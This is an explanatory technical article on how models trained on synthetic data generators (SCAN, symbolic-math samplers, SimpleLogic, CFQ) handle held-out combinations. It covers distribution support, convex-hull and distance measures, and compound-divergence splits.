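# How Models Trained on Synthetic Data Generators Behave on Combinations the Generator Never Produces

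## Data generators and held-out combinations

A synthetic data generator is a program that writes training examples for a machine-learning model. It combines parts according to rules and usually also computes the correct answer for each example. Researchers run the program many thousands of times, train a model on the output, and then test the model on inputs they choose. They are particularly interested in combinations of familiar parts that the program never produced during training. People handle such combinations all the time. For example, anyone who learns a new verb can immediately use it with "twice". Cognitive scientists have argued since the 1980s over whether neural networks can do the same.

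Many of these generators are grammars, random expression samplers or simulators. A grammar is a set of rules for building sentences. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (An and Du, 2026) uses a very short grammar, in which an expression is an action word such as "walk" or "jump", a modifier such as "twice" applied to an expression, or two expressions joined by a connector such as "then". Each grammar rule is paired with a rule for the meaning of the expression it builds. If "twice" repeats an action and "then" puts one action sequence after another, "jump twice then walk" means JUMP JUMP WALK.

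A random expression sampler builds formulas. It picks an operator, such as multiplication, fills each slot with a variable or another operator, and stops at a chosen size. The result might be x · sin(x), and a computer algebra program supplies the derivative, sin(x) + x · cos(x), as the answer to learn. A simulator samples the settings of a small world, such as the weight of a ball and the strength of the wind, and computes the outcome, such as where the ball lands.

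Researchers accept such small worlds because composition is hard to test in ordinary language models. When a model trained on web text handles an unusual combination correctly, it is hard to tell whether the model put the parts together or had already seen the combination, because the contents of its training set are largely unknown (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*). With a generator, researchers define the training distribution themselves, and the program can compute as many correct answers as they need. The model also sees no web text, unless it was pretrained on it. Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2024) add in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* that an English prompt may not call up the intended ability, so they give their models a dedicated symbol for each function.

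### Three tests of one model

A generator combines *components*, which may be words, functions, operators, or attribute values such as "heavy" in the simulator. Papers also call them primitives or modules. A *combination* is an arrangement of components, for instance one function applied after another. Even a small set of components can produce many combinations. Ramesh and colleagues start with 20 functions that rewrite short strings and one that leaves the string unchanged. Chains of five functions drawn freely from those 21 give 21⁵, or about four million, combinations.

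The sampling program for the small command grammar might use "twice" often and "thrice" rarely, and never apply "thrice" to "jump". The easiest test draws new commands from the same program with the same probabilities. The share the model gets right is its in-distribution accuracy, which generally needs to be high before results on a harder test can be interpreted. For example, Pruthi and colleagues trained their small models until the models got 90 to 100% of new input strings right on the combinations in the training set.

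A researcher can also create a frequency shift by keeping the same commands but changing how often they occur, so that "thrice" appears in half of the test commands instead of one in a hundred. The program could have generated every command in the test, and a model that does badly was probably trained on too few examples of the rare ones.

Testing on "jump thrice" is another matter, because the program gives that command no probability at all. The *support* of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives more than zero probability, and "jump thrice" lies outside the support although "jump" and "thrice" both lie comfortably within the model's experience. That makes it a held-out combination. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, write the condition down with sets. Let P be the components, R the rules for combining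 them, and C the pairings of particular components with a particular rule. Then

$$C_{train} \cap C_{test} = \emptyset, \qquad P_{test} \subseteq P_{train}, \qquad R_{test} \subseteq R_{train}.$$

The training and test sets share no combinations, but every component and rule in the test set also appears in training. For example, a model trained on "jump twice after run" and "run and turn left" is tested on "jump twice and turn left". Including the components and rules in training matters as much as holding out the combinations, because failure on a word absent from training doesn't show how a model combines words.

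### What the model writes and how researchers score it

A *direct model* trains on questions paired with only their final answers. A *step-by-step model* trains on examples that also include the intermediate results, and it writes these out before its answer. Suppose one function extracts the vowels from a string and another moves each letter one place forward in the alphabet. To apply both in that order to "cabe", the direct model has to produce "bf" immediately. The step-by-step model writes "ae" and then "bf", so each step requires applying only one function to a string already in the text.

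Outputs are usually scored by *exact match*, which gives 1 if the output matches the correct answer in every symbol and 0 otherwise. The model typically gets one attempt. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) generates this attempt with *greedy decoding*, which picks the most probable next symbol at each step.

Exact match is harsh on long answers. If a model gets each action right 97% of the time, independently, it gets a whole sequence of 30 actions right only about 40% of the time. Fu and Liu trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model, on commands with short action sequences and tested it on longer ones. Its outputs contained 98% of the kinds of action required and agreed with the correct pattern at 92% of positions, but only 23% were entirely correct. So a model can score low on exact match even if it makes only one mistake per answer.

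*Pass@k* gives the model k attempts, sampled at random, and counts a question as solved if at least one attempt is correct. Drawing exactly k samples gives a noisy estimate when k is small. According to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), Chen and colleagues, who introduced the measure for code-writing models in 2021, therefore draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and compute for each question

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

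The fraction is the chance that k samples picked from the n are all wrong. With 2 correct samples out of 10 and k = 5, the fraction is 56/252, so pass@5 is about 0.78. The estimate assumes that the samples are independent draws for the same question.

Pass@k adds to exact match by showing answers that the model can produce but doesn't favour. One of Fu and Liu's fine-tuned models solved 11% of the long commands with one sample and 24% with ten. Ten attempts at a yes-or-no question would raise almost any model's score, but a model won't guess a particular sequence of 30 actions by luck, so the correct sequence must have had appreciable probability on the additional commands solved.

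### SCAN

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, the benchmark that much of the later work builds on. SCAN pairs simplified English commands with action sequences. For example, "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP. "Opposite" means that the agent turns 180 degrees before acting, and "around" means that it makes four quarter turns and acts after each one. "Twice" and "thrice" repeat whatever they modify, "and" joins two sequences, and "after" joins them in reverse order. Thus "jump opposite left after walk around left" becomes LTURN WALK four times, followed by LTURN LTURN JUMP.

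The language has 13 words and 6 actions. Its grammar has no recursion, so the number of commands is finite. There are 34 basic phrases, from "walk" to "turn around right". Each can appear alone or be followed by "twice" or "thrice", which makes 102 phrases. A command is either one of these phrases or an ordered pair of them joined by "and" or "after", so the total is 102 + 2 · 102² = 20,910.

Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, updating an internal state, and then output actions one at a time. Such networks were the standard design for machine translation before the Transformer, the architecture of current language models, replaced them. Lake and Baroni split the commands into training and test sets in several ways and tried 180 configurations on each split. The table shows the best configuration for each split and the best overall, a two-layer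 LSTM.

| Split | Training commands | Test commands | Best for this split | Best overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 80% of all commands | the other 20% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Length | 16,990 commands needing up to 22 actions | 3,920 commands needing 24 to 48 | 20.8% | 13.8% |
| "Turn left" | "turn left" only on its own; all commands without it | longer commands with "turn left" | 90.3% | 90.0% |
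| "Jump" | "jump" only on its own; all commands without it | longer commands with "jump" | 1.2% | 0.08% |

The random split is close to an in-distribution test because, although no test command occurs in training, the halves of the test commands do. For example, "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice" was a new command, but each half had appeared in 83 training commands. The overall-best network still reached about 93% accuracy when it trained on only 4% of the commands, so networks of this kind were evidently good at swapping one known part for another.

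On the length split, almost all the successes came from the shortest test sequences, and accuracy dropped sharply between 25 and 26 actions. To test whether the networks were simply stopping too early, Lake and Baroni forced each output to the correct length. Accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2% for the best network on this split, but only from 13.8% to 23.6% for the overall-best network, so early stopping explained only part of the failures.

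The split holds out certain phrase forms as well as long sequences. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) notes that a phrase such as "walk around left thrice" needs 24 actions by itself, so no phrase of that form appears in the training set, but about 80% of the test commands contain one. Overall accuracy therefore can't show whether a network that fails here is unable to write long sequences or never learned to apply "thrice" to "walk around left".

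The best-known result, the contrast between "jump" and "turn left", is explained by where their actions appear in training. Even when "turn left" appears only as a bare command, its action, LTURN, also appears in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left". JUMP appears only as the complete answer to a one-word command. The network can therefore fit its training data perfectly without linking "jump" to the other verbs, and its internal states show that it did not link them: "run" lay close to "look" (cosine similarity 0.73), but the nearest neighbour of "jump" was "run" at 0.15.

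Lake and Baroni concede that the test may be too opaque for a network, because the training set contains no evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. They therefore added longer "jump" commands to the training set. With 8 of them, accuracy on the remaining ones was 38.3%; with 16 it was 77.8%, and with 32 it was 88.4%. This gradual climb is arguably more telling than the original near-zero accuracy, because a network that already had the rule "x twice means x, then x again" should have needed only a few examples to treat "jump" as a possible x.

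They also consider whether the experiments only confirm a basic principle of statistics, that training and test data should come from the same distribution. They reply that whether the distributions match depends on the level of description. The two sets differ a lot in their words and word frequencies but follow nearly the same rules, and people who have learned the rules have no trouble with the difference.

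All these accuracies come from an older type of network that few researchers would now choose for the task. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) reported that a large language model, code-davinci-002, solved 99.7% of the length split, up from 16.7% with ordinary prompting. Their prompt showed the model how to break a command into shorter ones and how to translate each kind of phrase, so it supplied the rules that Lake and Baroni's networks had to learn from their training data.

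Small Transformers trained from scratch still score zero on the "jump" split in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026). But in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) raised the scores of similarly small models from near zero to as much as 93% on their own variants of SCAN by adding 90 invented verbs to the training data. On the length split, Fu and Liu's fine-tuned models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, get 12 to 18% right, rising to 18 to 23% after further training that rewards correct final outputs.

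The first question in these experiments and their successors is whether the model has learned the rule by which the components combine, or something that only agrees with the rule on the training data. Despite its 90% accuracy, the "turn left" network could execute "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left", which makes it hard to believe that it had learned what "and" does. The second question is how widely a model applies a rule it has learned. It might apply the rule to every component or only to those it has often seen in that position, and to sequences of any length or only to those about as long as the ones in training.

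## What a generator can and cannot produce

In symbols, the support of a generator that draws input x with probability P(x) is

$$\mathrm{supp}\,P = \{x : P(x) > 0\}.$$

SCAN's support is easy to state because the grammar is finite and a short program can list all 20,910 commands. The definition needs a small change for a simulator that draws wind strengths from a continuous range, because every exact value has probability zero. In that case, a point belongs to the support if every region around it, however small, has positive probability.

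Training can at best determine a function on the support of the training distribution. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, write $f \equiv_P g$ when two functions f and g agree at every point of supp P. A model that has fitted its training distribution perfectly agrees with the correct function in this sense, but so do many functions that are wrong everywhere else. It would therefore be useful to know exactly where the support ends, which is harder to find out for most generators than for SCAN.

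### Every value, but not every pair

Suppose a generator draws circles, squares and triangles in red, green and blue, but never a red triangle. The *marginal* distribution of shape, which ignores colour, has all three shapes in its support, and the marginal distribution of colour has all three colours. The *joint* distribution, over shape and colour together, has only 8 of the 9 pairs in its support. A researcher who checks the attributes one at a time will find nothing missing. Even three pairs (a red circle, a green square and a blue triangle) are enough to cover every shape and colour.

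Wiedemer and colleagues build their definition of a compositional test on this difference. A training distribution P has *compositional support* with respect to a test distribution Q if the marginal supports are equal for every component k:

$$\mathrm{supp}\,P_{z_k} = \mathrm{supp}\,Q_{z_k},$$

where $z_k$ describes component k. Their own example uses pictures of two small figures that vary in position, shape, size and colour. In every training picture, at least one of the figures has a fixed base form. If each figure could take 100 forms, training would cover only 199 of the 10,000 pairs, yet both marginal supports would be complete. A network that learned to draw the pictures from their descriptions reproduced the training pictures almost perfectly and failed on the new pairs.

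Wiedemer and colleagues call a problem compositional only if every value of each component occurs in training. If a value is missing, such as a medium size or a very large one, the model has to interpolate or extrapolate within a single component, and it could fail for reasons unrelated to how it combines components.

### Possible, drawn and typical

A combination can lie in the support and still be absent from the training set. Take K equally likely combinations and N independent draws. One draw misses a particular combination with probability 1 − 1/K, so all N draws miss it with probability

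$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)^N \approx e^{-N/K}.$$

This is also the expected share of all combinations that the program never draws. When N = K, it is about 37%. The 21 functions of Ramesh and colleagues form 4,084,101 chains of five, so a training set of the same size would miss about 1.5 million of them. The program would need roughly K ln K draws, or 62 million, to reduce the expected number of missing chains to one. These chains are missing by chance, and a second run of the program could produce any of them, so a test on them measures in-distribution accuracy.

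The number of possible formulas grows rapidly with the number of operators. Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, trained a Transformer to integrate functions, using expressions with up to 15 operators. They allowed four arithmetic operators, 15 functions such as sine and logarithm, and 11 possible leaves (the variable x and the nonzero integers from −5 to 5). This gives about 1.2 billion expressions with exactly four operators and more than 10³³ with fifteen. Their largest integration training set has 40 million examples, so it omits nearly all the expressions the sampler could have drawn.

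Real generators rarely give all combinations the same probability. A combination with probability p is missing from N draws with probability $(1-p)^N$, which for very small p is practically 1. One of Lample and Charton's generators works backward. It draws a random function, differentiates it, and uses the derivative as the question and the original function as the answer. To produce the simple-looking question x³ sin(x), it would have to draw

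$$-x^3\cos(x) + 3x^2\sin(x) + 6x\cos(x) - 6\sin(x)$$

or an equivalent expression. That is possible, but so unlikely that Lample and Charton added another method, based on integration by parts, to obtain such examples.

Drawing examples uniformly does not solve the problem, because large examples usually far outnumber small ones. An extreme case is SimpleLogic, a family of logic puzzles introduced in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022). Each puzzle gives facts ("Alice is happy") and rules ("if happy and cautious, then sad"), and the solver must decide whether a further statement follows. A puzzle uses between 5 and 30 adjectives and at most four rules per adjective, and each rule has one to three conditions. In a uniform sample of these puzzles, over 99.99% have exactly 30 adjectives and 120 rules.

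A rough count explains the figure. With 30 adjectives, a rule has 30 possible conclusions and 4,089 possible sets of conditions, which makes about 123,000 possible rules. Each rule added to the list multiplies the number of possible puzzles by about 123,000, so nearly all possible puzzles have the longest lists. A puzzle with 10 adjectives and 12 rules has positive probability, but in practice it will never appear in a uniform sample.

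Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote two other samplers. One picks the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules, each uniformly from its permitted range, then fills in the puzzle at random. The other marks each adjective true or false, then draws facts and rules consistent with the marks. According to Zhang and colleagues, both can produce every puzzle in SimpleLogic, so they have the same support. Yet models trained on one sampler's puzzles lost much of their accuracy on the other's.

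The order of the random choices matters for formulas too. A simple sampler decides at each node, with fixed probabilities, whether to place a leaf, a function or an operator. Lample and Charton point out that this tends to produce deep trees more often than broad ones. They designed an algorithm that generates all trees of the same size with equal probability. A researcher who knows only the grammar can't tell which of these samplers produced the data.

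### What happens after sampling

Most generators also process what they draw. They throw away examples that they can't answer, rewrite others in a standard form, and drop those that are too long. Let a(x) be 1 if x survives these filters and 0 otherwise, and let s(x) be its simplified form. The model then trains on the distribution

$$P'(y) = \frac{\sum_{x:\,s(x)=y} a(x)\,P(x)}{\sum_x a(x)\,P(x)},$$

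whose support is the set of all s(x) with P(x) > 0 and a(x) = 1. To show that an expression y belongs to this set, someone has to find a draw that survives the filters and simplifies to y. To show that it doesn't, they have to rule out every such draw.

Lample and Charton's data went through all of these steps. Their *forward* generator draws a function, uses SymPy, a computer algebra program, to integrate it, and discards the function if SymPy fails. Some discarded functions, such as exp(x²), have no integral in terms of the usual functions, but others have one that SymPy can't find. A new release of SymPy that solved more integrals would enlarge the support without any change to the grammar. For second-order differential equations, one step is to solve an equation for a constant. This works only about half the time, and the generator skips the example when it fails.

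Simplification removes some expressions from the generator's output and adds others. The grammar allows 2 + x + 3, but the program rewrites it as x + 5, so the cleaned training data may contain no sums of the original form. Simplification can also create numbers outside the sampler's range of −5 to 5. The cleaning also removes expressions containing log(0) or √−2, and Lample and Charton drop anything longer than 512 symbols.

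Even a plain limit on size can be hard to interpret. The usual way of writing the integral of x³ sin(x) takes 18 operators if one builds the powers by multiplication and the number 6 as 5 + 1, as their sampler must. That is over the limit of 15. But the same function also equals

$$x(6-x^2)\cos(x) + 3(x^2-2)\sin(x),$$

which takes only 12. So the backward generator can reach the function after all, though not in the form in which most people would look for it.

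Deduplication raises similar difficulties. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Voigt, Habeck and Giesen, 2026) enumerates arithmetic programs with at most six operators and treats two as duplicates if their outputs agree, to floating-point precision, on every input in a chosen range. √(x · x) and x are therefore duplicates if the range contains only positive numbers, but not if it includes negative ones. Lample and Charton's simplifier makes no assumption about signs, so it leaves √((x−1)²) unchanged. The two projects would therefore identify different duplicates in the same list of formulas.

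### New under which description?

Suppose the training set contains x + sin(x) and the test set contains sin(x) + x. The test input is the same function, but it is a new string. It is also a new tree, since Lample and Charton treat even 2 + 3 and 3 + 2 as different trees. Adding a redundant pair of brackets changes the string but not the tree. Voigt and colleagues place each program in two spaces, using its tree for one and its outputs for the other, so a program can be familiar in one space and new in the other.

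The choice of components is just as open. If "red triangle" is treated as a single component rather than a colour and a shape, the model is missing a component and the test is not about combinations. Wiedemer and colleagues note that the same generator can have several decompositions, including a trivial one that leaves the components unchanged and does all the processing in the combining step. In SimpleLogic the adjectives carry no meaning, so replacing "happy" with "clever" throughout a puzzle produces a new string with the same logic.

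These descriptions are all correct, but they support different claims. Success on a test function that is just a rearranged training function is weak evidence that a model has learned to integrate, even if the string is new. So a claim that an input is "outside the support" is incomplete unless the researcher specifies which description they used.

### The convex-hull definition

Some researchers have tried to settle the matter with geometry. If every input is a list of numbers, and so a point in space, the *convex hull* of the training set is the set of all weighted averages of training points:

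$$\mathrm{Hull}(x_1,\dots,x_N) = \Big\{\textstyle\sum_i w_i x_i : w_i \ge 0,\ \sum_i w_i = 1\Big\}.$$

The convex hull of three points in a plane is the triangle between them. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, say that a model interpolates when a new point lies inside the convex hull of its training data and extrapolates when the point lies outside. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already proposed this definition, after a search of the machine-learning literature found no earlier one.

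By this definition, almost everything is extrapolation. Balestriero and colleagues start from a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about N random points in a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the probability that a new point falls in the hull of the existing points tends to 1 if N is larger than $2^{d/2}/d$ and to 0 if N is smaller. For d = 100, the threshold is about 11 trillion points. This is because most of a high-dimensional ball's volume is near its surface. The outermost 1% of the radius contains 3% of the volume in three dimensions, but 63% in 100 dimensions. New points therefore tend to land near the surface, farther out than averages of the existing points.

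Images have far more than 100 pixels, though they may fill only a thin, low-dimensional surface within the space of all possible pixel values. Balestriero and colleagues argue that a thin surface doesn't help if it bends. They sampled points from a one-dimensional curve that winds through many dimensions and still needed exponentially many points to keep new ones inside the hull. The number needed depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data. They found the same problem with the features that a trained network computes from an image. With 10 randomly chosen features from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, 90% of the ImageNet test images lay in the hull of the training images, but the share fell to 26% with 20 features and 1% with 30.

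They conclude that successful image models extrapolate all the time, so leaving the hull is no sign that a model will fail. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disagrees, arguing that the large number of neurons makes the dimension look higher than it is. He trained small networks on handwritten digits and small photographs, then used a second network to compress the activity of the last 128 neurons into a few numbers and rebuild it from them. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough for the original network to classify as accurately as before. In the compressed space, nearly all test points lay inside the hull.

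Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated a similar effect. They applied eight common compression methods to the corners of a high-dimensional cube. Each corner lies outside the hull of all the others, but in the resulting two-dimensional pictures many appeared to lie among the rest. Bonnasse-Gahot's compression is better motivated, since it keeps what the classifier needs, but it is still nonlinear, and a nonlinear map can move a point from outside the hull to inside it. Both sets of measurements can be correct. They show that whether a point lies in the hull depends on the coordinates, much as its novelty depends on the description.

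The two sides are closer on the more practical question, because neither thinks that hull membership predicts accuracy. When Bonnasse-Gahot compressed the activity to 16 numbers, about half the test points fell outside the hull, so he could compare the two groups. A test point's distance from the nearest training point predicted errors much better than whether it was inside the hull. Accuracy was usually high for points just outside the hull and lower for points inside it but far from any training example. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also finds every test image outside the hull, but describes the extent of the extrapolation as significant yet limited.

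For held-out combinations the hull is of even less use. Describe each coloured shape by six numbers, one for each colour and one for each shape, with a 1 for the colour and shape it has and 0 elsewhere. Any average of training points that equalled a red triangle would have to consist entirely of red things and entirely of triangles, and the training set contains no red triangles. The held-out pair is therefore outside the hull, and would be whichever pair the researcher had chosen to leave out. Yet the task may be easy. If the correct output is just a colour term plus a shape term, then

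$$f(\text{red triangle}) = f(\text{red circle}) + f(\text{blue triangle}) - f(\text{blue circle}),$$

and a model that has learned to add gets the answer from three training examples. The minus sign takes the calculation outside the hull but does it no harm.

### Why standard distances fail

Statisticians usually compare distributions by their probabilities instead of by their geometry. Two common measures are the total variation distance and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

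$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \max_A |P(A)-Q(A)| = \tfrac12\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \sum_x Q(x)\log\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}.$$

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set A of inputs. If the supports are disjoint and A is the support of P, then P(A) = 1 and Q(A) = 0, so total variation is 1, its maximum. The KL divergence is infinite because it divides by P(x), which is zero at every test input. As *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) notes, KL is usable only when the support of its first distribution lies within the support of its second.

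The table shows these measures for the generator that draws eight coloured shapes with equal probability and never draws a red triangle. It also includes the squared Hellinger distance, another measure that runs from 0 to 1.

| Test distribution | Total variation | KL(test‖training) | Squared Hellinger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The eight training pairs, equally often | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All nine pairs, equally often | 0.11 | infinite | 0.06 |
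| Red triangles only | 1 | infinite | 1 |
| Purple hexagons only | 1 | infinite | 1 |

Red triangles and purple hexagons get identical values, although the model has seen red things and triangles but no purple things or hexagons. The second row doesn't measure distance either. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (2022) derives a squared Hellinger distance of 1 − √γ when a share γ of the test comes from the training distribution and the rest from a distribution with disjoint support. Total variation is 1 − γ. Both depend only on the share of test inputs outside the training support, not on where those inputs are.

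A single unseen pair makes KL infinite, as in the second row, even if it accounts for only one test input in a million, which would give a total variation of just 0.000001. *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) notes that total variation can bound KL when inputs are discrete, provided the second distribution gives no element of its support a very small probability. A sampler with more than 10³³ possible outputs can't meet that condition, because some of those outputs must have very small probabilities.

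These measures matter because theorists use them to bound the errors a model can make on a new distribution. Suppose the loss on any input lies between 0 and B. With exact match, for instance, a wrong answer costs 1, so B = 1. A typical bound, which Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) use in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, has the form

$$R_{test} \le \hat R_{train} + 2B\cdot \mathrm{TV}(P,Q) + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

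Here $R_{test}$ is the expected loss on the test distribution, $\hat R_{train}$ is the average loss on n training examples, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The last term allows for an unrepresentative training sample and shrinks as n grows.

When the supports are disjoint, total variation is 1 and the middle term is 2B. For exact match, the bound then limits the error rate to 200% plus the training error, which every model satisfies because no error rate exceeds 100%. Even with no training error and unlimited data, the bound rules out some error rates only when total variation is below one half.

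The factor of 2 is not to blame. The difference between the expected losses is

$$\sum_x \big(Q(x)-P(x)\big)\,\ell(x) \;\le\; B\sum_{x:\,Q(x)>P(x)}\big(Q(x)-P(x)\big) = B\cdot\mathrm{TV}(P,Q),$$

where ℓ(x) is the loss on input x, so B would do in place of 2B. With disjoint supports that still leaves a limit of at least B, which the loss can't exceed anyway. No cleverer proof from the same ingredients will help. Take two models that are both perfect on the training support, and let one be right and the other wrong everywhere else. Their training losses are equal and so is the total variation, but their test losses are 0 and B.

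When the training and test distributions partly overlap, the bound can look useful but mislead. In the test on all nine pairs, 2B times total variation is 2/9, so a model with no training error should get at most about 22% wrong. But red triangles make up only 11% of that test, so a model could get every one of them wrong and still satisfy the bound.

On SCAN, total variation does not separate easy splits from hard ones. In all four of Lake and Baroni's splits, no command appears in both the training and the test set, so if one takes those two sets as the distributions, total variation is always 1. Yet the best networks' accuracy ranged from almost 100% on the random split to about 1% on the "jump" split. One could reasonably treat both halves of the random split as samples from the full list of commands, which would make the distance 0, but that choice is based on knowing how the researchers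 made the split, not on the distance between the two sets.

Other measures do reflect how far apart disjoint supports are. *Lipschitz-Constrained Discriminators in Generative Modeling* (2026) points to *integral probability metrics*, which compare the average values of many functions under two distributions and take the largest difference. If the functions can change only slowly from one input to the next, nearby distributions have similar averages even when they share no points. For example, if all the training probability is at 0, all the test probability is at 0.01, and the functions change by at most one unit per unit of distance, the metric is 0.01, whereas total variation is 1. Limiting the functions this way requires a definition of distance between inputs. That is easy on a number line, but for commands and formulas it means deciding, for example, whether "jump thrice" is closer to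 "jump" or to "walk thrice".

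## How held-out combinations are chosen and how far they lie from training

Standard distance measures can't rank held-out combinations by difficulty, so researchers control difficulty by choosing what to leave out of training, mostly with one of five procedures. A model can pass a test built with one procedure and fail a test of the same task built with another, as the SCAN splits showed.

### Five ways to build a test

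The simplest procedure is to list the combinations, shuffle them and hold out a share. Pruthi and colleagues do this with chains of two to six string functions, training a model on a random 80% of the chains of one length and testing it on the other 20%. If a function may follow itself, six functions make 36 ordered pairs, about 29 for training and 7 for testing. The chance that some function never appears first, or never appears second, in the training pairs is below 1 in 20,000. With a random split, the model therefore nearly always sees every function in every position during training, and the test measures only whether it can join functions it has not seen together. Pruthi and colleagues think that papers on the subject reach different conclusions partly because most rely on a few ad hoc splits of this kind.

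A harder test withholds a component from one role or position in training. The component still appears elsewhere, and other components fill that role. SCAN's "jump" split is an extreme case because "jump" appears in training only as a one-word command. The model can succeed if it treats the component as interchangeable with others in its class, such as other verbs.

Researchers can also set a limit on length or depth. Training then includes all the components and the ways of joining them, but only in combinations up to that limit. An and Du, for example, train models on commands with at most a few action words and test them on 200 commands of each size from 5 to 12. Longer commands also put words in positions that were always empty in training, which is a separate problem. Pruthi and colleagues avoid this problem by padding all chains to the same length with a function that leaves the string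 unchanged.

In the fourth procedure, researchers write two generators for the same task, train the model on the output of one and test it on the output of the other. Examples include Lample and Charton's forward and backward generators for integrals and Zhang and colleagues' two samplers of logic puzzles. The procedure tests whether the model has learned the task or regularities peculiar to one generator. Because researchers don't choose which combinations to withhold, it can be hard to say what was new about an input that the model got wrong.

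The last procedure starts from a trained model and searches for inputs on which it fails. A program proposes inputs, checks the model's answers, keeps the failures and alters them to make the next batch. SAGGA, a genetic search, does this for integrals. No data has to be held out of training, and the search can turn up weaknesses that no one thought to test. But a model that is right 99.9% of the time still fails on a thousand inputs in every million, and the search looks for those inputs, so the number of failures it finds doesn't estimate how often the model fails.

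### Maximum compound divergence

In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) used a measure and an algorithm to choose held-out combinations instead of choosing them by hand. Their measure compares the parts of the examples, while total variation compares whole inputs. Many parts appear in both the training and the test set.

*Atoms* are the generator's individual rules. For each example, the generator records a graph of which rules it applied and which rule's result fed into which. *Compounds* are pieces of these graphs, each a particular way of joining rules. In one illustration, a model trains on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" and has to answer "Who produced Inception?" The model has seen the verbs, names and question patterns in training, but it has never seen "who" combined with "produced".

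Small compounds sit inside larger ones, so counting both can count the same thing twice. Each compound therefore gets a weight of roughly 1 minus the probability that it occurs inside the larger compound that most often contains it. A compound that always occurs inside the same larger one has weight 0.

Let $p_k$ be the share of atom or compound k in training and $q_k$ its share in the test. The Chernoff coefficient is

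$$C_\alpha(P\|Q) = \sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\, q_k^{1-\alpha},$$

which is 1 when the shares are identical and 0 when nothing occurs in both sets. Keysers and colleagues define

$$D_A = 1 - C_{0.5}, \qquad D_C = 1 - C_{0.1},$$

where $D_A$, the atom divergence, uses the shares of the atoms and $D_C$, the compound divergence, uses the weighted shares of the compounds. The atom divergence is the squared Hellinger distance, applied to rules instead of whole inputs. In the compound divergence, the training share has the small exponent 0.1 and the test share has 0.9. A small exponent flattens differences between positive numbers: 0.45 becomes 0.92 and 0.05 becomes 0.74. Zero stays zero. So it matters a lot whether a compound occurs in training and much less how often.

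A toy case with two question patterns and two verbs shows the effect. The table lists its four compounds in the order "who directed", "did … produce", "who produced", "did … direct". Each pattern and each verb occurs in half the questions throughout, so the atom divergence is 0.

| Training shares (%) | Test shares (%) | Compound divergence | The same with both exponents 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
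| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 45, 45, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 45, 45 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 50, 50, 0, 0 | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| 50, 50, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 50, 50 | 1 | 1 |

For the split with shares of 45% and 5%, the coefficient is

$$2\,(0.45^{0.1}\cdot 0.05^{0.9}) + 2\,(0.05^{0.1}\cdot 0.45^{0.9}) \approx 0.12 + 0.72 = 0.85,$$

which leaves a divergence of 0.15. Equal exponents would make this split look harder than the one where half the test questions are of a type absent from training. The unequal exponents reverse the order, which is what one wants from a test of new combinations.

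To find a split, the algorithm starts with empty training and test sets and adds examples to them in turn. Each time, it picks the example that keeps the two divergences closest to their targets, and it occasionally removes an example to avoid getting stuck. A *maximum compound divergence* (MCD) split has the highest compound divergence the algorithm can reach with an atom divergence of at most 0.02. The first example is random, so different runs give different splits. The algorithm uses only the data to choose a split, without any model's answers.

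Keysers and colleagues applied the method to a new dataset, Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ). It has 239,357 English questions, such as "Did M0's spouse produce M1?", where M0 and M1 stand for names. The model must translate each question into a query for Freebase, a large public database of facts. The generator uses 443 rules, compared with 38 for SCAN. The three MCD splits have compound divergences of about 0.70.

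Three networks of the time, an LSTM and two kinds of Transformer, got 97 to 99% of the queries right on a random split but averaged 15 to 19% on the MCD splits. On SCAN, their accuracy fell from about 100% to between 1 and 6%. Many of the errors on CFQ were omissions. For example, when a question asked about a person who "executive produced and edited" three films, the best network's query left out the executive producing.

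Keysers and colleagues also built splits with divergences between zero and the maximum, and accuracy fell steadily as the divergence rose. On CFQ, compound divergence explained 81 to 88% of the variation in accuracy (R²), while the difference in length between training and test examples explained only 11 to 22%. According to *-CFQ* (2020), the relation also holds for architectures designed for compositional generalisation, but splits by output length were harder than their compound divergence would predict.

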